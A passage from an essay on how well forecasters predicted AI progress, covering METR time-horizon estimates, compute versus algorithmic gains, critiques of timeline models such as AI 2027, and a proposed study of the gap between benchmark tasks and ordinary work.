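| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 check of its tournament found the same error on near-term AI questions, and superforecasters missed by more than experts did. These misses are correlated, however. Todd traces many of his own to a single judgement. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one, and the new one continued. He also misread low test scores, treating a rise from 2 to 4 percent as equivalent to a rise from 10 to 12 when it is equivalent to a rise from 10 to 20. He says his forecasts became more accurate after he corrected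 both mistakes.

"Almost everyone" is a little too strong. In a survey that Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reviews, the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40 percent, and the best score was 40.7 percent. The median forecast was 12.6 points too low on a test of computer use and 20 points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skills. AI company leaders were, if anything, slightly too optimistic. Most forecasters also correctly expected little effect on employment or economic output so far.

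The time horizon seems to have helped somewhat. Todd forecast that the 80 percent horizon would reach six hours by the end of 2026, which looked on track in October, but his forecasts for the two tests in the table were far too low. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of very fast progress that relies partly on extrapolating METR's trend, is among the most accurate forecasts. Its authors estimate that events have moved 70 to 90 percent as fast as it described. That is good evidence about the early part of the scenario but says little about the later part, in which AI research becomes self-accelerating.

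Cotra's forecasts show that even a measurable question can be hard to score. In January 2026 her median forecast for the longest horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours. In February METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and by March she was guessing more than 100. METR reported 27 hours in November, which is much closer to her January forecast, but it used new, harder tasks, and she had been forecasting for tasks like the old ones. At one doubling every 3.6 months, February's 12 hours would have grown to about 75 by November. The 12-hour estimate was very uncertain, with a range from 5 to 66 hours, partly because the old set had only 19 software tasks longer than eight hours. Her question had no rule for what would count if METR changed the tasks, so neither forecast can be scored fairly.

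The inputs to the older models are even harder to check, because companies keep many of them private. In December 2026 Kaplan wrote that most of the recent growth in capabilities had come from algorithmic progress, and that outsiders had typically overestimated how much computation was used to train Claude models. Most of the Claude models released that year were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. A reader replying to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform* noted that the strongest ones could still have used more.

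If outsiders overestimated a model's computation tenfold, they would credit computation with a tenfold gain that came from algorithms. The total gain so far would be the same, so a forecaster extrapolating the total wouldn't notice the mistake. But it would affect her longer-range forecasts, because the size of the economy will soon limit spending that grows fourfold a year. Progress in algorithms doesn't have that limit, although it may have others. The mistake would also distort estimates of r, the returns to software research.

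### The assumptions that decide the date

The blogger nostalgebraist has complained that timeline models such as biological anchors and *AI 2027* apply elaborate statistics to inputs that hardly matter. On this view, the date depends largely on a few initial assumptions, such as that hardware will keep getting cheaper or that a software intelligence explosion is possible, and researchers would do better to test those. *Hurdles* raises a more basic worry, that the right hypothesis may not be among the ones anybody is considering. Many people who thought hard about AI in the 2010s didn't foresee language models, and careful updating between the wrong hypotheses wouldn't have helped them.

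Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the AI Futures Project, the team behind *AI 2027*, defending its choice of data by calling METR's measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". Even if it is, it could still be a poor guide to ordinary work. A better defence is that when a model's assumptions are explicit, critics can change them and see how the forecast changes, as Convergence Analysis did with Epoch's model. Simpler models can also show which inputs a forecast doesn't need. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) mentions that one of its researchers had published a simplified version of the AI Futures Project's current timelines model.

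The complaint is right about hardware prices and about the exact length of today's horizon, which gets the most attention in the news. An error of a factor of 2.3 in that length shifts the date by four months. But the complaint is wrong about algorithmic efficiency, which looked like one more secondary input in 2020 and shortened the wait by 11 years in the example. The doubling time has been informative too, since most of Todd's error came from not knowing whether it had really changed. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no measure of AI capability has steps of equal size, which is a good reason to distrust extrapolations over many doublings but less of a problem over two or three.

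The best question to investigate now seems to be whether the gap between METR's tasks and ordinary work is growing. Suppose a forecaster wants to know whether AI will handle month-long ordinary projects by the end of 2029. In the table above, AI reaches that point in March 2029 if the gap is constant and in June 2031 if it is growing, so learning that the gap is growing would change her forecast from a probable yes to a probable no. Halving the uncertainty about the current horizon wouldn't reverse her forecast.

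She could collect fifty pieces of real work from several employers, record how long each took the person who did it, and have people grade the results without knowing which came from an AI. Hong has already tested six models on work from a single employer, Epoch. To measure the rate of progress, she would have to repeat the test on the same tasks every few months and keep them private so that developers couldn't train on them. Two rounds six months apart would give only a rough doubling time, but she has to distinguish 3.6 months from about 7, which over a year is the difference between a tenfold improvement and a threefold one.
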